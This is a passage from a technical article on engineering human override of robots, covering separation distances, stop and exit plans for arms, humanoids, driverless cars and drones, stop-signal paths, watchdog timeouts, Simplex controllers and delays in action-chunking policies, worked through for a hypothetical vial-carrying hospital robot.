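S_h is how far the person moves while the system reacts and the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot moves while the system reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while stopping. *C* is the intrusion distance, and the last two terms are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small arm, the UR5: 0.3 m/s for the arm, 0.8 m/s for the person, 0.08 s to react, 0.15 s to stop, 0.08 m for intrusion and 0.02 m for each uncertainty. Assuming the arm moves at full speed until it stops, the terms add up to about 0.37 m. The paper justifies 0.8 m/s by the small size of the workspace. That is half the walking speed in ISO 13855, and using 1.6 m/s would raise the distance to about 0.56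 m, so the choice needs a better justification.

In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross (2016) analysed the method for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They used mathematical analysis and tests to examine the distance equation, its input values and its expected performance. In their description, an external observer system built into the workcell does the monitoring. The time this system takes to locate a person therefore belongs in the reaction time, and its position errors belong in the margins. At the vial robot's closing speed of 3.1 m/s, each extra tenth of a second spent locating the pedestrian adds 0.31 m to the required distance.

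Many installations use a simple form of the method. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at its normal speed while both fields are clear, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. As an illustration, if the protective field ended 1 m from the arm and the warning field ended 3 m from it, the arm would run at half speed when a person was 2 m away.

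A controller that checks only the present gap can go wrong because, as *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out, the gap may become much smaller while the robot brakes. If a pedestrian is 2.5 m in front of the vial robot and both keep approaching until the robot stops, 0.12 m is left between them. The paper's controller predicts the smallest gap that would occur during a stop and allows only commands that keep the predicted gap above the limit.

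The prediction is only as accurate as the stopping time it uses. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies whether a walking robot could meet machine-safety standards. The robot's stopping time depends on the policy that keeps it balanced and on where it is in its stride. The paper uses the longest measured stopping time to bound the separation distance and restricts the robot's speed and route, but it does not claim a certified distance. Wheeled robots brake more predictably, though a wet floor or a heavier tray would still change the vial robot's braking.

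### Planning for the slow cases

ISO defines the response time of a protective device as a maximum, and Pilz advises using the highest of ten measurements for *T*. The maximum is needed because the robot also has to stop when the network is slow. Suppose a stop command usually takes 0.1 s to arrive, but one in a hundred takes 0.5 s. The slow commands barely change the average, but if supervisors stop a group of these robots 20 times a day, one stop is late about every five days, and that robot travels an extra 0.6 m.

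The limit should therefore hold for a high percentile of delays, such as the 99th or the 99.9th, depending on how often people use the override and how bad a late stop would be. Ten measurements are reasonable for brakes, which vary little from stop to stop, but too few for a wireless link, because ten tests have a 90% chance of missing a delay that occurs once in a hundred. Adding up the percentile delays of each step can also mislead, since a congested network may slow the video and the stop command together.

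A watchdog can limit the delay from the link. If the robot brakes whenever 0.3 s pass without a valid signal (an illustrative setting), it travels at most 0.45 m after losing the link before the watchdog triggers. The engineer can then use 0.3 s as the longest transmission time, however slow the worst message is. A shorter timeout lowers this limit but causes more unnecessary stops, each of which shakes the tray.

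The human's response time has no comparable upper limit. A supervisor who is looking at another screen may take five seconds to notice a problem, and the robot covers 7.5 m in that time. Taking over the steering usually takes longer than pressing a stop button because the supervisor must first understand the situation. A budget based on the reaction time of an alert person who expects a hazard is more realistic for a demonstration than for the middle of a night shift.

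Some harms happen too quickly for even an alert supervisor to prevent. If a pedestrian steps out of a doorway 1 m ahead of a robot moving at 1.5 m/s and stands still, the robot reaches them after 0.67 s, about a third of a second before the supervisor's command. The scanner would stop the robot in 0.86 m, with 0.14 m to spare. If the pedestrian keeps walking towards the robot, the scanner is also too slow at that speed. The robot would have to pass the doorway at about 0.6 m/s, and more slowly once the engineer adds the reaching distance and the uncertainties.

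A supervisor therefore can't be the only protection where people can appear at such short range. A remote override is still useful there. A scanner that watches a flat plane near the floor can miss an open drawer at tray height, but a supervisor who sees the drawer from 5 m away has time to stop the robot. Supervisors are also better placed to handle slower problems, such as a spill, a blocked route or a delivery to the wrong bench. The specification should list the hazards that leave a supervisor enough time to respond and assign the rest to automatic functions.

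### What the stopping method costs in lost work

If a cautious limit makes a robot stop for everyone within several metres, the robot does little work in a busy aisle. Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, measured this loss of productivity at the University of Udine. They had 27 volunteers walk repeatedly into the workspace of a Franka Emika arm while it moved between four points. A depth camera tracked each volunteer's body, and a controller checked 20 times a second whether the arm had to stop. All the stops were automatic.

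The experiment compared three ways of calculating the stop. The first finds the shortest stop that the arm's joints can make from their current position and speed, within their limits on acceleration and torque. The second picks the shortest feasible time from a list of preset stop times. The third always uses the worst case, a 0.40 s stop from the arm's maximum speed. All three methods allowed for a person approaching at 1.6 m/s. In the main test, volunteers walked back and forth along a straight line during a task that takes 30 s without interruptions.

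| Method | Mean stop time | Radius of the safety zones | Task time | Share of time standing still | Stops per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised stop | 0.17 s | 0.46–0.47 m | 35.5 s | 15.8% | 7.3 |
| Search through preset times | 0.20 s | 0.60–0.62 m | 42.5 s | 21.8% | 16.3 |
| Fixed worst case | 0.40 s | 1.75 m | 90.4 s | 65.0% | 20.1 |

The optimised stop cut the task time by 61% compared with the fixed worst case. The arm and the volunteer were both active in the arm's workspace for about 80% of the task, against less than 1% with the fixed method. A second test, in which volunteers walked around the table, compared only the two adaptive methods. The task again took less time with the optimised stop, at 45.8 s against 55.4 s with the other method.

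Stopping 0.23 s sooner shortens the person's possible approach by 0.37 m, which explains only part of the reduction of about 1.29 m in the radius. The other 0.9 m or so comes from how each method treats the arm's movement. The fixed method uses the arm's maximum speed throughout the reaction and the stop, while the optimised method uses its actual speed and, for the stopping distance, counts only movement towards the person.

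The gain would probably be smaller in a factory that already slows its robots in a warning field, since the fixed method in the experiment only stopped the arm. The volunteers were aged 22 to 40, had no mobility problems, and walked at a steady pace along marked paths. They were told not to let the robot affect them. The team had developed the two adaptive methods itself. However, Scalera and colleagues suggest that the differences could be larger for heavier robots, whose stopping depends more on their dynamics.

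The vial robot could adjust its distances to its load in the same way. With an empty tray it might brake at 4 m/s² (an illustrative figure), which would cut the distance it needs from an approaching pedestrian from 2.38 m to 1.50 m, before adding the reaching distance and the uncertainties. A robot always set for a full tray would keep the longer distance on every return trip. But the adjustment is safe only if the robot detects its load correctly. If it treats a full tray as empty, it may stop short of the pedestrian and still brake hard enough to throw the vials at them.

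## Choosing what the machine does when it is overridden

An override that meets its time limit can still cause harm if the machine responds in the wrong way. Standing still is the right response for many machines, but for others it creates a new hazard, and cutting the power may do so too.

| Machine | If the power goes | If it stands still with the power on | Usual exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm, nothing in the gripper | Brakes lock the joints | Little risk | Stop and stay |
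| Arm gripping a load | The load may fall | Little risk, unless the gripper has trapped someone | Hold the load or set it down |
| Two-legged robot | It falls | It has to keep balancing | Sit or kneel, then cut power |
| Car in a traffic lane | It may lose steering and coast | Other vehicles may hit it | Reach the shoulder or kerb |
| Multi-rotor drone that has lost its link | It falls | It hovers until the battery runs low | Fly home or land |

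The fixed arm is the easiest case, but Universal Robots' *AI Accelerator Safety*, a manual for running AI programs on the company's arms, warns that someone may mistake a long pause for a stop, and the arm may then move suddenly. Halting at a bad moment can also create a lot of work. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* describes a robot that suspends all movement when something unexpected happens, and the time needed to put the manufacturing cell right varies considerably depending on when the robot halts.

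The choice is harder when the machine is holding a load. OSHA notes that grippers often run on compressed air, typically at 80 to 90 psi. If a stop releases the air, a gripper that needs pressure to stay closed drops its load. If the stop traps the air, the gripper keeps hold of the load, but also of any hand caught in it. A gripper held closed by springs won't drop its load in a power cut, but it needs a manual release that a bystander can work.

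### Two-legged robots

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. In a Wall Street Journal report from a Chicago trade show, carried by Mint in July 2026, safety engineer Michele Silva warned that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Some models weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg). As a simplified example, if a robot 1.8 m tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, and it could land on anyone within 1.8 m.

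Neura Robotics, a German company, builds an 80 kg humanoid called 4NE1. Its founder told the Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The collapse releases as much energy as a fall, roughly 700 J if the robot's centre of mass drops 0.9 m, but over a much smaller area. A person 1 m away would probably be safe, but someone kneeling at the robot's feet would not. Neura described the design but gave no test results showing how often the robot lands where it should.

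Sitting down under power is gentler. Digit 5, the newest humanoid from the US company Agility Robotics, detects people and avoids them, stops or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In the promotional video, it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. The robot triggers these movements itself, but a human stop command could end in the same posture. However, if sitting takes 2 s (an illustrative figure), a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m before the robot is down. Sitting also requires power and working joints, so the robot still needs a controlled collapse for when sitting fails.

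In its third generation, Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. Agility later added a category 1 stop, which Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists alongside a safety controller rated at performance level d. When someone presses the emergency stop, the actuators keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The emergency stop therefore depends on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed.

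Dexmate, a company in California, avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheeled bases, with the battery and electronics low down. Its co-founder told the Journal that the robot "will not fall". That is probably true on a level floor, but reaching for a high shelf with a heavy box raises the centre of mass, and braking hard could then tip the robot over. Wheels also can't climb stairs or cross rubble, so legs still suit some sites better.

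At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid fell on its back after its remote-control link failed, and its limbs kept thrashing, according to *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng. Staff held it down by hand instead of using a remote shutdown or an emergency button. A robot already lying on the floor cannot fall, so its exit plan should cut the power at that point. The plan therefore has to depend on the robot's posture as well as its task.

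In September a humanoid in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), citing Reuters. He was unhurt, but an operator can't use a stop button that the robot has knocked away. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes another robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out sparks. The Journal also mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and one that kicked a small child at a performance. These are press reports of viral videos, and few of them establish a cause. Humanoid makers told the Journal in July that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by their robots.

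### The planned standard for balancing robots

No published ISO standard fits these machines. According to ISO's proposal for a new one, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. Agility Robotics proposed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that could become unstable without power.

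The Serbian standards institute (ISS) listed *ISO/WD 25785-1* as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 ISO had a committee draft out for consultation, which is still an early stage, and a wider vote on a revised draft is to follow. DIN, the German standards body, opened a project in March 2026 for a German and European version. The Journal's report says the ISO panel expects to publish by mid-2028. Until then, a manufacturer has to argue its case from the general standards and its own tests. Research doesn't fill the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards are adapting more slowly than the technology is developing.

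The standard would not have covered most of the mishaps above, even if it had been in force. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, which leaves out restaurants, shops and stage shows. It also excludes household robots, medical robots, and robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls. A second part, on how to integrate the robots into a workplace, has yet to be written.

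### Cars and the minimal risk manoeuvre

When a driverless car can't continue driving, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing itself to a stop either in its lane or on the shoulder. The resulting state is called a minimal risk condition. The car may stop because of a fault, because it has reached the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or because of an event its designers didn't foresee. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and an occupant grabbing the controls.

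The term means only the lowest risk available at that moment, which may still be unacceptable. For example, stopping in a lane may be tolerable in a city but deadly on a motorway, because approaching drivers need much more distance to stop. A driver travelling at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 163 m, compared with 37 m at 50 km/h (illustrative figures).

Stops on city streets cause other kinds of harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles that obstructed people or failed to respond to them. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at once, clustered in the travel lanes of narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach, and blocked access to the neighbourhood. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In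 2026, also in Austin, a car stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away by hand. The collection draws on news reports and public hearings and doesn't count the stops that went well, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

Kröger and Brettin focus mainly on what happens after the car stops. A remote operator may leave it where it is, return it to traffic, or "limp" it slowly to a better place. Moving it is also risky because the operator's connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may be surprised when a car they thought was parked moves. Under the EU rules for fully automated vehicles, the car may leave its stopping place only once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. The rules barely cover a car whose fault remains, and the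 operator may find it unacceptable either to leave the car there or to move it.

Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive at all where its minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable place. The decision would then be made in advance, without time pressure, but it would close some roads, such as long tunnels without a shoulder, to driverless cars. Their conclusions come from brainstorming sessions on five of the causes, with at most eight participants, so the suggestion still needs data on how often and where cars stop.

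### Drones that lose their link

A drone that loses its radio link can't receive an override, so its designers have to program its response in advance. A typical lost-link procedure starts a timer when the signal disappears. If the signal doesn't return in time, the drone climbs to a preset height, flies straight back to its take-off point and lands. Other settings make it hover, land where it is, or continue its route. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it circles. Air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft away only if the operator has told them beforehand which procedure the drone will follow.

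Cutting the motors is rarely a good option for a multi-rotor drone in flight. Ignoring air resistance, a drone at 40 m would fall to the ground in just under 3 s and hit it at about 28 m/s. Cutting the motors can still be right in an extreme case, such as when a drone over an empty field is heading for a crowd.

Flying home is dangerous for a drone when its stored plan no longer matches the surroundings. The preset height may be lower than a new crane. Indoors, climbing to that height takes the drone into the ceiling. If it took off from a boat, the recorded take-off point may now be open water. A drone 2 km away that flies at 10 m/s needs 200 s to return in still air but 400 s against a 5 m/s headwind, and its battery may not last that long. Jamming can block both the radio and satellite positioning, so the operator can't override the drone and it can't navigate home. The plan therefore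 needs an alternative that doesn't depend on satellites, such as descending slowly where the drone is, unless it is above a road or a crowd.

Whether a drone should land immediately or fly on depends on what is below it. An operator should choose the procedure for each stretch of the route and change it as the drone passes over water, roads or people.

### Approved exits and withdrawn permission

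*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Automation World, applies similar reasoning to industrial robots. Software engineers call an operation atomic if it either happens completely or not at all. Physical actions are not atomic. A robot can be stopped halfway through pouring acid, for example. Stopping midway can create its own risks, so each phase of a task needs an approved exit plan.

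Gill-Lakhowal says existing schemes may already define some exits. PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, separates holding, stopping and aborting. ISA-88, a standard for batch processes such as mixing chemicals, has similar commands. Valves often have a fail position, open or closed, for when they lose power or air. He advises engineers to check what these schemes cover, since a valve that fails closed, for example, has no effect on an arm holding a beaker beneath it.

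He also separates withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe and still be unauthorised. The difference affects how much time the machine has to exit and what equipment it can use. If a scanner detects a pedestrian, the machine has to stop before reaching them. If the machine detects a faulty joint, its exit can't depend on that joint. But if a customer cancels an order, the machine is working properly and nobody is in danger, so it can finish lowering a load before it stops. If someone withdraws permission because they suspect an intruder has taken control of the software, however, the machine should treat the withdrawal as a software fault and rely only on parts the intruder can't reach.

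The forum post *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?* presents a simpler authorisation tool, an open-source layer that rechecks a robot's approval just before dispatching each command and withholds the command if the approval is no longer valid. This works well for preventing an action that hasn't begun. Once an action is under way, withholding the next command doesn't determine how the robot stops. Depending on the motion controller, the arm may hold still or keep moving at its last speed until a watchdog expires.

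The exit also needs permission, but only for a narrow action such as "drive to the nearest bench and set the tray down". Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting who approved the exit, how quickly the withdrawal reached the actuator, and what authority existed throughout the action. With that record, an investigator could tell an approved exit from a robot that carried on working.

### When a longer exit becomes a way of not stopping

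One objection to a longer exit is that a person who tells a machine to stop wants it to stop right away. A longer exit also gives a faulty machine more time to do damage, and it gives designers an excuse to ignore the command. A manufacturer could call the rest of the delivery an "exit" and have a robot that never really obeys.

An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 supports the objection. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which struck her and braked. The robotaxi then tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 6 m. Pulling over is normally a sensible exit, but the car had failed to detect that she was underneath it. People nearby may also be unable to tell an exit from disobedience. Tandon and colleagues, who list the dragging among their incidents, also list a robotaxi that the police had stopped and that moved forward again after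 the officer walked away.

The objection is decisive for emergency stops. Someone who presses the stop button may have seen something the sensors missed, so the machine should never finish its task first and should make the shortest stop that doesn't create a greater danger. For a humanoid, that may mean taking two seconds to sit down.

The case for an immediate stop is weaker when permission is withdrawn, provided the exit has limits the planner can't extend. An independent controller should enforce a maximum time, distance and speed, and end the exit if the machine exceeds any of them. The exit should start no new step of the task, and any movement that adds energy, such as accelerating or lifting a load, needs its own justification. The emergency stop has to work throughout. After a collision or an unexplained contact, the machine should stay where it is until a person has looked at it.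 A longer exit is usually worth having if these limits are in place; otherwise, an immediate stop is the better default for any machine that can stand still safely.

### Exit plans for the vial robot

The engineer can now write the exit plans for the vial robot. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Phase | Emergency stop | Permission withdrawn | Link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the bench | Cut power | Stay | Stay |
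| Lifting the tray | Stop the arm on its path; keep the gripper closed | Lower the tray back onto the bench | Lower the tray back onto the bench |
| Driving with a full tray | Brake hard; keep the tray level | Brake gently, then drive at 0.3 m/s to an approved bench within 10 m | Brake gently; hold the tray; call staff |
| Setting the tray down | Stop the arm; leave the gripper as it is | Finish lowering, let go, move the arm clear | Finish lowering, let go, move the arm clear |
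| Returning empty | Brake hard | Park at the side of the aisle | Brake; call staff |

A detected fault rules out some of these exits. With a faulty arm joint, the robot can't lower the tray, so it stops and waits for a technician to lift the tray off. With a faulty scanner, it can't drive to a bench because it might not detect people on the way. If the tray comes down on someone's hand, the emergency stop leaves the hand trapped, so the arm needs a manual brake release that staff can reach.

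If the robot loses its link, it stands still in the aisle, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation doesn't let it operate without an active supervisory function. It shouldn't stand in front of a fire door, so the planner could follow Kröger and Brettin's suggestion for cars and keep the robot out of the stretch by the door until the link is strong and the way past is clear. A ledge on the chassis under the tray would help with long waits, since the arm could lose power without dropping anything.

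The hardest entry in the table is braking with a full tray. Suppose the vials are 20 mm wide inside and filled to 5 mm below the rim. Under steady braking, the liquid rises at the front wall by *ra*/*g*, where *r* is the inner radius, *a* the deceleration and *g* gravitational acceleration. If the braking starts abruptly, the first wave can reach about twice that height. At 2 m/s² the wave reaches about 4 mm and stays in the vial, but at 4 m/s² it reaches about 8 mm and spills.

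With a scanner and a 0.2 s delay, the robot needs 0.86 m to stop gently from 1.5 m/s and 0.58 m to stop hard. If a pedestrian stands still more than 0.86 m away, gentle braking is enough. Between the two distances, only harder braking prevents a collision. Closer than 0.58 m, the robot hits the pedestrian either way, but more slowly if it brakes hard: at 0.5 m, the impact speed is 0.8 m/s instead of 1.2 m/s. When the scanner triggers the stop, the controller can choose the lowest deceleration that still avoids the person,

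a = v²/(2(D − v × t_response))

where *D* is the distance to the pedestrian. At 0.7 m this gives 2.8 m/s². A person who presses the red button is probably within arm's reach, so the emergency stop should brake hard without calculating anything. That is clearly right if the vials hold salt water. If they hold a strong acid, a splash could injure the person more than a bump at walking pace would, and the risk assessment has to compare the two.

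It is better to avoid the choice between a hard stop and a gentle one than to make it in the last half-metre. At 1.0 m/s the robot can stop gently in 0.45 m, which is less than it needs for a hard stop from 1.5 m/s, but it would take 30 s instead of 20 s to travel a 30 m aisle. The arm could also tilt the tray during braking to keep the liquid in, but this works only while the arm and its controller are working, so the emergency stop can't rely on it. Caps on the vials would let the robot brake hard from full speed.

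## Building the path from the button to the motors

An exit plan has no effect until the command reaches the drives. The override path is everything between the human command and the actuators, and each part adds delay and can fail. The vial robot has two paths, a wired one from the red button on its chassis and a wireless one from the supervisor's desk.

### The wired stop

The delays in this table are illustrative.

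| Component | What happens after a press | Delay | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Forces two closed contacts apart | 5 ms | The contacts come loose from the button head |
| Two pairs of wires | Current stops flowing in both | Negligible | A crushed cable joins the wires, and current keeps flowing |
| Safety relay | Opens its output contacts | 20 ms | A contact welds shut |
| Drives | Begin to brake the wheels | 10 ms | The drive ignores its input |
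| Brakes | Springs close them after standstill | Not part of the response time | Worn linings slip |

The robot travels about 5 cm during the 35 ms response time. Current flows through the button's circuit whenever the robot is allowed to move, and pressing the button interrupts it. A cut wire or a loose plug therefore also stops the robot. If the circuit had to send current to stop the robot, a broken wire would disable the button and nobody would notice.

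Safety circuits use two channels to guard against dangerous faults, which are those that keep the current flowing. Each of the button's contacts controls its own relay, and either relay can stop the drives by itself. If each channel has a hidden fault on one day in a thousand, and the faults are independent, both are faulty on about one day in a million. But a single event, such as a trolley crushing the whole cable, can disable both channels at once. This is called a common-cause failure.

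The contacts in an ordinary relay can weld shut after many operations, and the machine then keeps running when someone presses the button. In a safety relay, a mechanical link joins each power contact to a monitoring contact, so the monitoring contact can't close while the power contact is welded. The relay checks that the monitoring contact has closed before it permits a restart. Staff therefore discover a weld when they try to reset the robot after a test, but only if they test the button from time to time.

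For a category 1 stop, the relay first commands the drives to brake, then removes their torque after a fixed delay. Suppose that delay is 0.5 s, slightly longer than the robot needs to brake hard from 1.5 m/s. If a drive fails to respond to the braking command, the robot travels another 0.75 m under power before the relay removes the torque. Some drives monitor their own deceleration and remove the torque as soon as the speed fails to drop, which prevents most of that extra travel.

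### Enabling devices

A stop button works only if someone presses it, whereas an enabling device lets the machine move only while someone holds a switch. Most of these switches have three positions. The middle one allows motion, and the machine stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, because a startled person may do either. After a hard squeeze, the person has to release the switch completely before the middle position works again.

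Technicians use these switches when they stand close to a robot in manual mode. The vial robot's joystick could have one too, which would show that the supervisor's hand was on it, but not that the supervisor was looking at the screen. An enabling device also can't replace the emergency stop, because motion can resume without a reset as soon as the person grips the device again.

### The wireless stop

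Because a radio link has no current to interrupt, the supervisor's console should send a message every 50 ms (an illustrative interval) containing either "run" or "stop". Pressing the button changes every later message to "stop", so one lost message delays the stop by only 50 ms. If the console transmitted only when someone pressed the button, losing that one message would mean the machine never received the stop command. Each message also needs a serial number, a time stamp and a checksum so that the receiver can reject old or damaged messages.

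These illustrative delays add up to the 0.2 s in the time budget.

| Component | Delay | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Console reads the button and sends the next message | 50 ms | The program freezes and keeps sending "run" |
| Radio and building network | 50 ms | Congestion, or a gap between two access points |
| Receiver on the robot checks the message | 20 ms | It rejects a valid message because a clock is wrong |
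| Safety controller commands the stop | 40 ms | A wrong setting sends the command nowhere |
| Drives begin to brake | 40 ms | As in the wired circuit |

In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) cite a network delay of 13 ms for a robot controlled by a remote computer over a wired connection in perfect conditions, and say it could easily exceed 20 ms in a more realistic setting. The delay over a hospital's wireless network may well be longer.

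The frozen console is the most deceptive of these failures. If separate parts of the program read the button and send the messages, the part reading the button can crash while the other keeps sending "run". The same routine should do both, so that a crash also stops the messages.

### How long to wait for a silent link

When choosing a watchdog timeout, the engineer has to weigh how far the robot travels before the watchdog triggers against the number of needless stops.

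Suppose the network loses one message in a hundred, at random, and the robot stops when *n* messages in a row are missing. The console sends 72,000 messages an hour, so the expected number of needless stops per hour is

72,000 × 0.99 × 0.01ⁿ

Real networks also lose messages in bursts. Suppose the robot switches access points ten times an hour, and the link carries no messages for 0.22 s each time. All of these figures are illustrative.

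| Timeout | Travel before the watchdog triggers | Needless stops from random losses | With access-point changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (*n* = 2) | 0.15 m | 7 an hour | 17 an hour |
| 0.2 s (*n* = 4) | 0.30 m | 1 in 1,400 hours | 10 an hour |
| 0.3 s (*n* = 6) | 0.45 m | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1.0 s (*n* = 20) | 1.50 m | Almost none | Almost none |

In this example 0.3 s is the best timeout, because a longer one would let the robot travel farther before stopping and prevent almost no additional stops. Before choosing a timeout, the engineer needs to record how long the silent gaps last along the whole route at busy times. An engineer who used only the average loss rate would choose 0.2 s, and the robot would shake its tray ten times an hour.

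If even 0.45 m is too far, the robot can begin to slow gently after 0.15 s of silence and make a full stop after 0.3 s. Most short gaps would then only slow it slightly. Better radio coverage would also help, as would a lower speed where coverage is poor. If staff complain about stops, the engineer shouldn't lengthen the timeout without recalculating the distance the robot needs.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

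The software that is best at braking a robot with a full tray may be too complex for anyone to verify. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, pairs such software with a simple controller that engineers can verify. According to Crenshaw (2008), this lets a system keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe a system with an unverified high-performance controller, a safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of them controls the machine. The safe controller may do no more than stop the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also says that the two controllers need not offer equivalent functions. The vial robot's safe controller would have to brake with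 the tray level and, in some phases, carry out the rest of the exit plan, but it wouldn't have to deliver anything.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Engineers call the states where this is possible the recoverable region. Because the monitor decides only at intervals, it must check whether the machine could leave the region within one decision period, not just whether it is inside now (Islam, Murthy and colleagues, *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*).

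Suppose the vial robot is approaching a parked trolley at 1.5 m/s, and the monitor decides every 0.1 s (illustrative). The complex controller may continue only if

D > v(t_period + t_response) + v²/(2a)

where t_period is the time between decisions and the other symbols are those of the distance formula. With a 0.2 s response and gentle braking at 2 m/s², the limit is 1.01 m. Without t_period it would be 0.86 m. A monitor using the shorter limit could let the robot continue at 0.87 m, and by the next decision only 0.72 m would be left. The safe controller would then hit the trolley at about 0.8 m/s. If the complex controller can accelerate between decisions, *v* has to be the highest speed it could reach.

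Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a wheeled delivery robot whose top speed is also 1.5 m/s. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path, as it would on a pavement. Before it drove, they calculated which combinations of sideways error and heading error each safe controller could correct at different path curvatures. During driving, the monitor predicts the state the learned controller's next action would produce. It allows the action only if at least one safe controller could recover from that state at every curvature the robot may meet during the recovery.

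The rule for handing control back is stricter. The monitor calculates

V(x) = xᵀPx

where *x* contains the two errors and *P* is a fixed matrix that weights them. It returns control to the learned controller only when V(x) ≤ αc. Here *c* marks the edge of a smaller region around the path in which the safe controller is stable at every curvature, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. The robot therefore has to be well inside that region first, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

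Each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, so a time allowance based on the average would have been far too short. Jäger and colleagues report that the system kept the robot within its limit when they injected faults. But the limit covers only distance from the path, so the result doesn't show that the robot would avoid a pedestrian standing on the path.

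Simplex can fail because its recoverable region comes from a model of the machine, and a wet floor or worn brakes can make that model wrong. Jäger and colleagues used a more realistic simulator to find out how much further ahead the monitor had to predict once the robot no longer followed the ideal equations. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) added a monitor for such uncertainty and a more robust safe controller, which can handle some physical failures as well as software faults.

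Shared sensing is harder to fix. If both controllers rely on one camera, neither will brake for a glass door that the camera can't detect. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicated computing remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. It favours using different algorithms or sensors. The monitor can also finish its calculation too late. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. Making the region smaller avoids some of these problems, but the robot then switches to its safe controller more often and does less work.

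### Policies that commit to blocks of actions

Many learned policies issue movements in batches called action chunks, or blocks. These policies include vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives the example of a block of 50 actions at 50 Hz, which takes 1 s to execute. If the robot accepts new commands only between blocks, a command waits up to 1 s, and half a second on average. The vial robot travels up to 1.5 m during that wait, before it begins to brake.

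Many robots execute only part of a block, often about half, before they compute a new one. That would reduce the longest wait to 0.5 s and the distance travelled during it to 0.75 m. According to Black and colleagues, shorter blocks make a policy more responsive but can also make its movements jerky, because successive blocks may follow different strategies.

Computing a block also takes time. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that the model π0 takes 76 ms on a powerful graphics card, nearly four times the 20 ms that each action lasts at 50 Hz. Black and colleagues therefore compute the next block while the robot executes the current one. Their method, real-time chunking, freezes the actions that the robot will execute before the new block is ready and fits the rest of the new block to them. This makes the movement smoother, but new input can't change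 the frozen actions. With a delay of 300 ms, which the method tolerated in their tests, the vial robot would travel 0.45 m while executing frozen actions.

With real-time chunking, the reaction time is at best the length of one computation, or about 50–70 ms for π0. The review claims this is the upper limit, but *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an event just after a computation starts has to wait for the next one. If each computation takes T_c and a new one starts every T_b, the reaction time is equally likely to fall anywhere between T_c and T_c + T_b.

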